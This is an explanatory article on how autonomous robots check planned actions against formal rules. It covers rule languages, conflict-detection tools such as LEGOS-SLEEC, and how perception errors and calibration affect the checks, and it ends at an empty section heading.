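# Logic-based safety checks for autonomous robots: testing rules against what the robot perceives

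## What it means for a robot to check itself against rules

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions as it works. Some of these robots carry explicit rules about what they must, may or must not do, written in a form that a computer can reason with. A program called the *checker* tests each planned action against the rules before the motors move. It reasons from *facts*, which are statements about the world that the robot treats as true, false or unknown, and from two kinds of rules. A *physical rule* describes how the world behaves, such as "an unsupported object falls". A *behaviour rule* specifies what the robot should do or avoid, such as "do not hand a hot drink to a sleeping person".

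Rules like these are attractive in practice because people can read, debate and change them, and because logical deduction from true premises never produces a false conclusion. But a robot gets most of its premises from software that interprets data from cameras, microphones and other sensors, and that software makes mistakes. If a premise is false, the robot can reason correctly and still take the action the rule was meant to prevent.

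### One request, from camera to curtain

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, worked through an example that later researchers have often reused. Their robot helps a person get dressed at home. It has arms for handling clothes, several cameras that track the user's posture and limbs, speech recognition, a touch screen and a link to the home automation system, and the user wears a smartwatch that can detect falls. The team began with a rule, based on respect for the user's autonomy, that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. This can conflict with the user's privacy, so they added an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. An "unless" clause of this kind, which cancels or replaces what a rule requires, is called a *defeater*.

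Suppose a half-dressed resident now asks the robot to open the curtains. Speech recognition converts the request into a fact, "the resident asks for open curtains", which the robot stores as true. A program trained to classify pictures of people processes a camera image, and the robot stores "the resident is dressed" as false. The robot's planner proposes a command to the curtain motor. Before the robot sends the command, the checker evaluates it against the rule and the two facts and finds that the rule forbids it. The robot leaves the curtains closed and tells the resident why.

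Once the program has classified what the camera sees, every step is mechanical, and anyone with the rule and the two facts could repeat it on paper. But if the classification is wrong, the robot can do the wrong thing even though the checker works correctly. The robot might mistake a beige jumper for bare skin and refuse a reasonable request to open the curtains, or mistake bare skin for a beige jumper and open them when it shouldn't.

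### Implication, satisfiability, consistency

In its simplest form, the rule in this example is "if the resident is undressed, then the robot does not open the curtains." A statement of the form "if this, then that" is called an *implication*. A truth table defines its meaning by showing whether the whole statement is true or false for each combination of true and false parts.

| Resident is undressed | Robot opens the curtains | The rule holds |
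|---|---|---|
| false | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| true | false | true |
| true | true | **false** |

Only the last row breaks the rule. While the resident is dressed, the rule holds whatever the robot does, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false.

A set of statements is *satisfiable* if at least one row of the table makes all of them true. Three rows make the rule true. If we add the fact that the resident is undressed, only the row with closed curtains remains. The rule and the fact are therefore *consistent*, meaning that some assignment of true or false to whatever is still unknown makes both true. If we also add the plan to open the curtains, no row remains, so the checker rejects the plan. Statements *entail* another statement if it is true in every row where they are all true. The curtains are closed in every row where the rule holds and the resident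 is undressed, so the rule and the fact entail closed curtains.

Now suppose that a wardrobe door blocks the camera and the value of "undressed" is unknown. The plan to open the curtains still has one row left, in which the resident is dressed. The rule, facts and plan are therefore consistent even though the resident may be undressed, so consistency is a weaker property than safety. In *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, Qu and Veres (2018) test rules, facts and plans together while the robot operates. In safety-critical situations, they therefore rule out any action that would break a rule under some combination of the undecided facts.

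A missing fact does not always matter, though. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated a longer version of the curtains rule into logic, with a further defeater for a highly distressed user. Sensing settles three of their variables: whether the user asks for open curtains, is dressed, and is highly distressed. The rule then settles what the robot has to do:

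- If the user asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, the robot must not open them and must explain why.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, the robot must open them.

If a highly distressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it must open them whether or not the user is dressed. The checker can therefore derive this obligation even with the camera covered. The decision then depends entirely on the software that detects distress from a face or a voice.

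### Three questions

A checker, or the engineer who builds one, can put three different questions to this material:

1. Do the rules contradict each other?
2. Do the rules contradict what the robot holds to be true?
3. Would the planned action break the rules?

A set of rules can pass a plain satisfiability test and still contain a conflict. If the curtains example is written as two rules, "open the curtains when the resident asks" and "keep them closed while the resident is undressed", the pair passes because both hold as long as nobody asks. The rules conflict only when an undressed resident asks. Engineers therefore need to know whether the robot can obey all the rules in every situation that could arise, which is a much bigger search than finding one situation in which it can.

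The way the rules are encoded also matters. Troquard and colleagues use one variable for the obligation to open the curtains and a separate one for the obligation not to. The logic allows both to be true at once unless someone adds a statement that they exclude each other. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) write out such exclusions one by one in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. For instance, one line of their model forbids simultaneous obligations to open and to close a door.

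Contradictions between rules and facts mostly involve physical rules. Suppose the bedroom camera places the resident in the bedroom while her smartwatch places her in the kitchen, and a physical rule says a person can be in only one room at a time. No behaviour rule or proposed action is involved, but either the physical rule or at least one stored fact must be false. The contradiction doesn't show which. The absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence that the stored facts are correct, because a single false fact, such as that the resident is dressed, can be consistent with everything else the robot has stored.

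Testing the planned action is the step that protects the resident, but the result is unreliable if the rules and facts are already contradictory. In classical logic, a contradictory set of statements entails every statement. A checker that rejects an action when the rules, facts and action cannot all hold will therefore reject everything, including staying put, while one that approves an action when it can derive a permission will approve everything.

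### Checks at the desk and checks on the robot

Engineers can check the rules for contradictions at *design time*, before the robot is switched on, because this requires no sensor data. The other two questions depend on current facts and plans, so the robot must answer them repeatedly at *run time* as the world changes.

De Sanctis and colleagues built a system that checks a robot's rules for errors and then applies them while the robot operates. Their example is a humanoid that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. It follows nine SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which cover matters such as privacy, meals and exercise. At design time, the team translates the rules into an executable model and searches it for typical errors, such as rules that can never fire and rules that set the same variable to opposite values. At run time, one component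 turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm", which in their model means 26 degrees Celsius or more. A second evaluates the rules against those conditions and produces obligations, and a third turns the obligations into tasks that override whatever the robot had planned.

The team tried the system on 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it produced the expected obligations in every one. Obligations arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a change of conditions, which is quick enough for opening doors and offering snacks. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that, and much of the rest went to communication and bookkeeping. The experimenters ran the tests with a small wheeled robot and fed in the conditions artificially so that its own perception could not interfere. The result is therefore good evidence that the software reasons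 correctly from conditions to obligations, but the tests did not measure how often a robot in a real rehabilitation centre would get the conditions right.

Logical checks work alongside older protections that need far less knowledge. A force limit caps how hard an arm can press, whether it is holding a cup or a person's wrist. An emergency stop halts the machine when somebody presses the button. Neither depends on facts about clothing, consent or distress, so both are hard to fool, but they can't help a robot decide what to do about the curtains. De Sanctis and colleagues also keep some safety problems outside their rules, leaving severe physical problems during exercise to the robot's basic mission logic.

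Developers can also train a model on examples or feedback until it tends to act safely, without writing down any rule that a checker could apply. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe the resulting guarantees as statistical, because training makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out. They favour adding a layer outside the model that inspects each proposed action at run time, an approach they take from robotics and have applied to systems for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. Their observer is itself a model, and they claim no absolute formal guarantee, because the system must estimate the state of an interaction and social norms are hard to define exactly.

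### Two early designs

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a component for armed military robots called the *ethical governor*. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a recent framework for supervising machine behaviour, lists it among its closest conceptual predecessors. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out. It turns perceptual data into logical statements and tests any proposed use of lethal force against prohibitions from the laws of war. If any prohibition applies, the governor vetoes the action. If none applies, it permits force only when a rule of engagement requires it and the expected collateral damage stays within a set level. In one simulated mission, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral and its control software proposed an attack. The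 governor blocked it because the soldiers stood in a cemetery, which the rules treated as protected cultural property. The design assumes that the robot can identify its targets accurately and quantify its own uncertainty, which Arkin's team acknowledged was a major assumption.

Before a robot acts, the *consequence engine* developed by Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory simulates each available action and its effects on the robot and on people nearby. Under the rule in Winfield's *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes one of the actions that are safe for itself; otherwise it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the person. Suppose somebody is walking towards a hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives example scores of 0 for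 a safe outcome, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Bumping into the walker is normally forbidden, but the rule permits it here because a collision is less unsafe than a fall.

Winfield's team tested the idea with small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the human. The robot rescued a single "human" every time. The team then added a second "human" that was also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. The videos showed that the robot failed because it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other and changed course, losing the seconds it needed. Each choice followed the rule, but the rule did not require the robot to finish a rescue it had begun.

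Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, could examine on a five-by-five grid. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to reach them, that human did not end up in the hole. This is about as much as a proof about a checker can show, and the guarantee depends heavily on the robot judging danger and paths correctly. On the grid, the simulated environment supplied correct facts about both. In the laboratory, the hole was virtual, and the experimenters had given the robot its position.

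The engine needs correct facts about the present, but its simulations also rely on simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they are going, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes. The same paper reports that the wheeled version evaluated every possible action on a coarse map, while a later version for humanoid robots sampled only some of them. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments with the later version, in which one humanoid kept another, again standing in for a person, from coming to harm.

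### Where rule checking stands in 2026

Most robots now in service are single-purpose machines that repeat one task, so they have little use for a rule about undressed residents. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million. Care assistants are still early attempts. Humanoid shipments are projected to rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to around 82,000 in 2026. The same paper calculates that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

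Logic has a longer record in robotics than the care examples suggest. A survey by Daniele Meli and two colleagues, which Meli summarises in AIhub's *Think like a human* (2023), found logic programming in household automation, manufacturing, search and rescue, and the navigation of several robots at once. Much of that work uses logic to plan tasks, writing out the conditions and effects of each action, and the same methods can test a plan against a prohibition. Meli says the main open limitation is the amount of computation needed to combine logical deduction with probability, which is a problem for a checker that depends on uncertain perception.

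Research on explicit social rules is active and often examines how the rules depend on what a robot can sense. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) separates the capabilities a robot needs to detect that a norm applies from those it needs to satisfy it. A duty to help a resident who has fallen has no effect if the robot cannot recognise a fall or has no way to call a nurse. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) returns to the curtains example and rewrites the rule as a chain of cases, as groundwork for fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the user is highly distressed" can be partly true. Other researchers now apply similar checks to plans produced by language models, which may be as unreliable as the facts the robot perceives.

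## Writing the rules and finding conflicts before the robot runs

Before engineers can check rules for conflicts at design time, someone has to translate the rules from sentences that a nurse or a lawyer would recognise into formulas. A program then searches for situations in which the robot could not obey all the formulas. It can only find conflicts that the formal language can express, so engineers have to choose the language first.

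### Three rule languages

In the simplest language, every rule is an implication between variables that are true or false. Troquard and colleagues show how to turn a rule with any number of "unless" clauses into a few implications. An off-the-shelf satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, can then process them. The language cannot represent time, so it can express a duty to open the curtains but not to open them within half an hour.

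Checking the rules can also take a long time. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of such rules entails an obligation is coNP-complete, so on the hardest inputs, every known algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also identified an easier class, in which every condition is a negated variable and every obligation is a plain one. But conflict checking depends on statements such as "opening and not opening exclude each other", which fall outside that class. For a care robot with a few dozen rules, this is mostly a theoretical worry, since modern solvers routinely handle much larger formulas.

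The SLEEC language adds time to its rules, which have the form "when this event happens, then respond within this deadline". It separates *events*, which happen at an instant, from *measures*, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. A request or a smoke alarm is an event, while "the user is undressed" is a measure. A response can also be a temporary ban, such as not calling for help for four minutes, and an "otherwise" clause can supply a second duty if the robot misses the first deadline. Lawyers and ethicists can read these rules without much training. Finding conflicts is harder, though, because a checker has to consider when things happen as well as whether they happen.

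Neither language can state a permission or rank one rule above another, but defeasible deontic logic can do both. The *defeasible* part lets contrary evidence override a rule, and the *deontic* part adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a method for writing traffic rules in this logic. The method uses strict rules, which always hold; defeasible rules, which can be overridden; and a superiority relation, which specifies which of two rules takes priority. It also has defeaters, but unlike those in SLEEC rules, they can only block a conclusion, not replace it with another.

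In the basic version of defeasible logic, a program can work out every conclusion from one set of facts in time proportional to the length of the rule set, but a search for conflicts has to try many sets of facts. The logic is also sceptical, which means that if two rules support opposite conclusions and neither outranks the other, it draws neither conclusion. This keeps the conclusions free of contradictions, but it makes a conflict between two duties easy to overlook, because the robot then appears to have no duty at all.

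### What "unless" means

Troquard and colleagues argue that "the robot should open the curtains unless the user is undressed" means only "if the user is not undressed, the robot should open the curtains". Most people would also take it to forbid opening them for an undressed user, but on this reading a robot that did so would not have broken the rule. Their test is whether a speaker can take back the suggested meaning without contradiction. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" can continue with "but if she is in Rome, she may still attend remotely", so the first half leaves open what Ana does in Rome. Rule writers who want a ban have to add one, as the full curtains rule does with its "in which case" clause.

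Two exceptions in a row create a different ambiguity. Troquard and colleagues nest them, so the second exception applies only if the first one holds. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* describes a version of the SLEEC language in which the last exception whose condition is true applies, regardless of the earlier ones.

| First exception holds | Second exception holds | Nested reading | Last exception wins |
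|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | default duty | default duty |
| yes | no | first replacement | first replacement |
| no | yes | **default duty** | **second replacement** |
| yes | yes | second replacement | second replacement |

Both readings of the curtains rule lead to the same action in its third row, where the user is dressed and highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains. The readings lead to different actions in an exercise rule from De Sanctis and colleagues. When a patient stops exercising, the robot by default waits a minute and shows the next exercise, but the rule has three exceptions. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot offers encouragement. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks on its screen what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

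The two readings give different results for a patient who finishes every repetition and then feels dizzy. On the nested reading, the first exception does not apply, so the robot shows the next exercise. On the other reading, it alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the nested order so that the robot would not call a nurse for somebody who merely lacked motivation, and they handle severe problems outside the rules. But a clinic could easily write the same words and mean the other reading.

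The chain of cases that *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses instead of "unless" avoids the problem. The robot reads the chain from the top and stops at the first case that applies. The exercise rule then has two possible forms, and its authors have to pick one:

- If the patient did enough repetitions, show the next exercise; else if the robot has not yet encouraged them, encourage them; else if they have no physical problem, ask what they want; else alert the nurse.
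- If the patient has a physical problem, alert the nurse; else if the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want; else if they did too few repetitions, encourage them; else show the next exercise.

### Five defects

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines five defects that a set of SLEEC rules can have. It also introduces N-Check, a method for finding them, and LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that implements the method. The definitions use *traces*, which are timed records of events and of the value of every measure at each moment. A rule set allows every trace that breaks none of its rules.

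- A rule is *redundant* if removing it would allow no new traces. Suppose the robot must give a signal as soon as a dressed user asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request then adds nothing. If the 20 becomes 40, the rule matters again.
- A rule is in *vacuous conflict* if the robot is bound to break some rule whenever this one applies.
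- A rule is in *situational conflict* if the robot is bound to break some rule when this one applies after a particular history. Vacuous conflict is the extreme case, in which every history leads to trouble.
- A rule set is *over-restrictive* if it rules out something that the robot is supposed to do. If the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and must leave within 15 minutes of the call, it has to leave by minute 25. It therefore can't keep the person company for half an hour.
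- A rule set is *insufficient* if the robot can obey all of it and still do something that the authors wanted to prevent. The curtain sentence about the undressed user is insufficient by itself, because it contains no ban.

The paper uses two curtain examples to show how the two kinds of conflict differ. In the first, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of any request. If a dressed user asks at noon, the robot must open the curtains by 12:30 but keep them closed until 12:40. The rules clash this way whenever a dressed user asks, so the first rule is in vacuous conflict. A plain satisfiability test would still pass the pair, because both rules are satisfied if nobody asks.

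In the second example, the rules conflict only after a particular sequence of events. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes after someone calls support. Another, an artificial rule that keeps the arithmetic simple, forbids opening them for 30 minutes after a request from a dressed user. Someone calls support at minute 1, so the robot has until minute 41. At minute 11 the curtains are still closed, and a dressed user makes a request. The resulting ban lasts until minute 41, which covers all the time the robot had left. If the request had come at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40 and left the robot one minute. If the robot had opened the curtains at minute 5, it would have satisfied the first rule before the ban began. The two rules are compatible most of the time, and somebody reading them side by side could easily miss the problem.

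### Turning the search over to a solver

LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into first-order logic, which can express "every request" and "some opening". The 30-minute rule becomes:

*For every request q made while the user is dressed, there is an opening o such that time(q) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(q) + 30.*

An extra axiom ensures that each measure has only one value at any instant, so the solver can't make the user dressed and undressed at once. To check for a vacuous conflict, the tool requires the rule's trigger to occur at least once. In the first curtain example, the rule then requires the curtains to open within 30 minutes of the request, while the other rule forbids opening them in the first 40 minutes. No opening time meets both conditions, so the solver reports no solution. The tool can check for three of the other defects by changing only the added requirement.

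| Defect | What the solver receives | The defect is present if |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | the other rules, plus a case that breaks this one | there is no solution |
| Vacuous conflict | all the rules, plus a case that triggers this one | there is no solution |
| Over-restriction | all the rules, plus the behaviour that the authors want | there is no solution |
| Insufficiency | all the rules, plus the behaviour that the authors fear | there is a solution |

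Situational conflicts need a different method, because the tool must find a history after which *every* possible future breaks a rule, and a satisfiability solver looks for one solution at a time. N-Check searches for a moment when a rule applies but another duty, which the robot can't escape, already blocks the required response. This shortcut works because every deadline and ban in the language covers an unbroken stretch of time. Every conflict found this way is real, but N-Check can miss what Feng and colleagues call *transitive* conflicts, in which nothing blocks the response yet but a later duty is certain to.

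When the solver finds no solution, it produces a proof, which the tool traces back to the rules to highlight the clauses responsible. When a rule set is insufficient, the solution shows step by step how the robot can obey every rule and still cause the harm.

### Nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including a home-care robot, a dressing robot, a forest-protection system, a hospital triage system and a monitor for driver attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, 15 to 39 per system. They reviewed the rules by hand before the tool checked them. The check took 20 to 46 seconds per system on an ordinary laptop.

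| Defect | Confirmed by the rule authors | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The confirmed defects in this breakdown add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for the same 233 rules, so the pattern is more informative than any total.

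The manual review probably explains why there were no vacuous conflicts, as people tend to notice a rule that never works. The situational conflicts were harder to see. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in use. Eight of the 20 situational conflicts were in the driver-attention monitor, which also had both cases of over-restriction.

More than half of the confirmed defects were gaps. The rule authors made 60% of their repairs by adding a rule and only 10% by deleting one. All six spurious reports also concerned gaps, and arose because someone had described a feared behaviour too broadly. The group had to discuss some of these, for example to decide whether the rules should prevent a patient from disconnecting a health sensor.

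The people who judged the results had also written the rules and co-authored the paper, although the team kept them separate from the tool's developers. Nobody planted known conflicts to see how many the tool would find. The study is therefore good evidence that the reported conflicts are real, but it doesn't show how many the tool missed.

### Newer tools

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, from March 2026, compares LEGOS-SLEEC with another toolkit, SLEEC-TK. SLEEC-TK translates rules into a notation for timed processes and checks them in pairs, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set together. Checking in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three or more rules. For example, a robot can obey any two of the rules "open the curtains or switch on the lamp", "do not open the curtains" and "do not switch on the lamp", but not all three.

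The same paper gives a conflict that a pairwise check does find. A home-care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user has fallen and does not agree to a call, it must not call for four minutes. If the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3 but may not call before minute 4. The paper suggests cutting the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot some time to call within the two-minute window. An exception for smoke would also remove the conflict, and would let the robot call as soon as the alarm sounds.

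Other work tries to make the reports easier to use. Kolyakov and colleagues added an editor that catches typing mistakes and undefined events, and limited the diagnosis to the measures relevant to the conflict. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved problems faster with the new version, but results from four people working on different case studies aren't enough to estimate how much faster it is.

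Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a language model to explain conflicts and propose repairs. A model checker still determines whether a conflict exists, so a poor explanation from the language model can't override a conflict the checker has found. Two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair rule sets with four planted problems. Each group fixed two problems by hand and all four with the language model, which took one group half the time allowed. Some participants had trouble with the syntax of the suggested rules.

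Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, start with the goals behind the rules. They use fixed templates to turn each goal and task into SLEEC rules, which they then check with LEGOS-SLEEC. Their example is a set of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict when a patient switches to partial consent during outdoor tracking. One generated rule stops the tracking, while another requires the system to carry it out within 300 seconds of starting. Because the rules come from goals, the designers can trace the conflict to a clash between monitoring the patient and respecting a change of consent.

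### Conflicts in traffic rules

Road rules are public, detailed and full of exceptions. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) reports that researchers have translated part of the German road code into temporal logic, which can express the order and duration of events, and Queensland's overtaking rules into defeasible deontic logic. Much of the research on formal traffic rules tests whether a car obeys them, which is a separate question from whether the rules conflict.

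In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) modelled two junction rules from the UK Highway Code as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. Under Rule 170, for example, the model car moves from "at the junction" to "on the junction" only if there is a safe gap, no pedestrian ahead and no risk of a collision. They planned to run the automata for several rules side by side and use a model checker to look for contradictions, but did not do so in the paper.

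Alves and Schwammberger expected to find conflicts such as the one involving the green arrow. One rule requires cars to stop at a red light, and another allows them to turn at a red light that has a green arrow. In a language with only duties and bans, these rules conflict unless someone writes the arrow into the red-light rule as an exception. In defeasible deontic logic, the arrow can be a permission that outranks the duty to stop. They also expected cars to need priorities that depend on the situation, which raises the wider problem of how to rank conflicting rules. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) addresses consistency in a different notation, which describes how traffic situations develop.

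Traffic rules can also have gaps. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for automated cars. Under one rule, right of way is "given, not taken". Cars can obey this rule while all waiting for each other forever, so the paper suggests adding a requirement that some car must be given the right of way.

A program by Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026), in *MakSafe*, checks compliance by testing a car's possible manoeuvres against a rule that any collision must be more than two seconds away. In their test, a car travelling at 5 metres per second reaches a fork. The car ahead on the left is moving at the same speed, and the one on the right at 2 metres per second. The program finds the left lane safe and the right lane unsafe, and a single check takes well under a millisecond. The program does not compare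 rules with each other, so if a second rule closed the left lane, the time-to-collision check would not reveal in advance that the car had no permitted lane.

### Rules the robot can always obey

A rule set is *realizable* if the robot can obey it whatever the environment does. Satisfiability requires only one trace that satisfies all the rules, and that trace may depend on the environment behaving favorably.

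A robot might have two rules, "open the curtains within ten minutes of a request" and "never open the curtains while the resident is undressed". They are satisfiable together, since the resident can ask and then get dressed in time. But if she asks and stays undressed for ten minutes, the robot has to break one of them. The robot can't control whether she gets dressed, so no program can guarantee that it obeys both.

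A rule set can be unrealizable even if there is a right action for every possible future. Suppose the curtains take a minute to move, and the rules require that one minute after a request, they are open if the resident is dressed at that point and closed if she is not. The robot can achieve either outcome if it starts in time, but it has to decide whether to start the motor before it knows whether she will be dressed, because she may put on or take off a dressing gown during that minute.

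In the second curtain example from Feng and colleagues, N-Check reports a conflict at minute 11 that a robot could avoid by opening the curtains as soon as someone called support. But the conflict is unavoidable if a dressed user asks at minute 0, a carer calls support at minute 1, and the user asks again at minute 25. The two bans then cover minutes 0 to 55, while the duty runs out at minute 41, so even a robot that acts immediately can't obey both rules.

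*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* considers a car's duty never to hit anyone from behind. Even a car that has driven faultlessly can end up unable to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, which makes the duty impossible to meet. The paper replaces it with a duty not to deliberately ensure a collision, and this duty lapses once the collision is certain. The car can always meet the new duty, though it is weaker than the original.

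Testing for realizability takes a lot of computation because the search has to find a response that satisfies the rules for everything the environment might do. For rules in linear temporal logic, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rules. Designers can limit the computation by stating assumptions about the environment, such as that a user makes at most one request an hour, but the guarantee then holds only while those assumptions are true.

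### What a clean result leaves unproved

The solver tests the formulas but cannot check whether they express the intended rules. Small errors occur even in carefully written work. The if-else version of the curtains rule in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* begins with "if the user is dressed, then open the curtains" and leaves out the request. Read literally, it would have the robot open the curtains for anyone who is dressed. The 2026 paper with the smoke-alarm example gives the ban on calling as four minutes in its list of rules and three minutes in its discussion. A conflict checker would accept the curtains rule as written, and it could not determine which duration was right.

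Templates like those of Silva Junior and colleagues remove some of this risk, because the same goal always produces the same rule, but a person still has to describe the goal correctly. Language models can do more of the work, but they can misread a sentence. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, cites TR2MTL, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules. The evaluations of N-Check, LEGOS-SLEEC and the language-model assistant count defects within the formal rules, but do not report how often a formal rule differs from the intended norm.

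A team can estimate that rate for its own rules with the tools it already has. Two people translate the same norm separately, and the solver tests whether each version makes the other redundant. If not, it returns a trace that one version allows and the other forbids, and the people who wrote the norm can decide which version they meant. This method won't catch a misunderstanding that both translators share.

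An insufficiency check that finds no problems covers only the harms that somebody thought to list. If nobody listed the risk that a neighbour might see in through the open bedroom door, the check will not find it. The solver also treats the robot's measures as correct by definition. It tries traces in which the user is dressed and traces in which she is not, but none in which the robot is wrong about this.

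## Turning sensor data into facts the rules can use

The rules refer to conditions such as "the resident is undressed", but a camera produces only a grid of coloured pixels. Several programs have to work out from those pixels whether the conditions hold.

### From pixels to a stored fact

A *detector* marks a region of the image, labels it "person" or "bed", and gives the label a score between 0 and 1. A *tracker* then compares the new image with earlier ones to match detections of the same person or object. Without the tracker, the robot couldn't identify the person now standing by the wardrobe as the one who just asked about the curtains.

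To find out whether that person is dressed, the robot can use a classifier trained for the purpose or a *vision-language model*, which answers written questions about images. The model's plain "yes" or "no" doesn't show how probable each answer was. Such models assign a probability to every possible next word, so software can compute a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

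Engineers have to *calibrate* the scores, which means adjusting them until answers that score 0.75 are right about 75% of the time. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) uses a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to images with known answers. If residents were dressed in only 80% of the images that scored about 0.9, the curve turns later scores of 0.9 into roughly 0.8. This works as long as the robot's surroundings resemble those images, so a curve fitted in daylight may be badly off under a bedside lamp.

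Rules in ordinary logic can't use a probability, so the software compares it with a threshold and stores the result in the *world model*, the robot's description of the objects, people and places around it. Storing the probability, the source and the time as well is helpful, because a resident who was dressed at eight o'clock may be in the shower by ten past, and a probability high enough for one rule may be too low for another.

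### What a mistake costs

Suppose that one resident in five is undressed when asking for open curtains, and that the detector is right 95% of the time whether or not the resident is dressed. These numbers are invented, but they show how to set a threshold. In 1,000 requests, the detector would produce these reports:

| | Report: "dressed" | Report: "undressed" |
|---|---|---|
| 800 dressed residents | 760 | 40 |
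| 200 undressed residents | **10** | 190 |

Of the 770 "dressed" reports, 10 (1.3%) are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Suppose exposing an undressed resident is 100 times worse than refusing to open the curtains for a dressed one. Opening the curtains after all 770 reports would do 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of harm, and refusing every time would do 760. The robot should therefore refuse or look again, even though each "dressed" report is 98.7% likely to be right.

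More generally, let *p* be the probability that the resident is undressed. The average penalty is then 100*p* for opening the curtains and 1 − *p* for refusing. Opening is better only if 100*p* < 1 − *p*, so *p* has to be below 1/101 (just under 1%).

The same detector can pass this test in one room and fail it in another, because the share of "dressed" reports that are wrong depends on how many residents there are undressed. If half the residents who make a request after a bath are undressed, a "dressed" report is wrong 5% of the time. In a lounge where 1% are undressed, it is wrong about 0.05% of the time.

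A second look helps if it can correct the first. If two "dressed" reports had independent errors, the chance that the resident is undressed would be 0.07%. But a detector that has just mistaken bare skin for a beige jumper will probably make the same mistake a second later. With these numbers, a second report is enough only if fewer than three-quarters of the detector's mistakes recur. Moving the camera or asking the resident is likely to help more than taking another picture from the same spot.

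Some software doesn't correct for this problem. The household robot planner in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) multiplies the odds from successive images, which treats each image as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, if five images each give a wrong answer a probability of 70%, the combined probability of that answer is 98.6%. The paper proves that the robot's estimate eventually becomes good enough to plan from, but the proof assumes that the model favors the correct answer whenever the relevant object is visible.

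### When "unknown" becomes "false"

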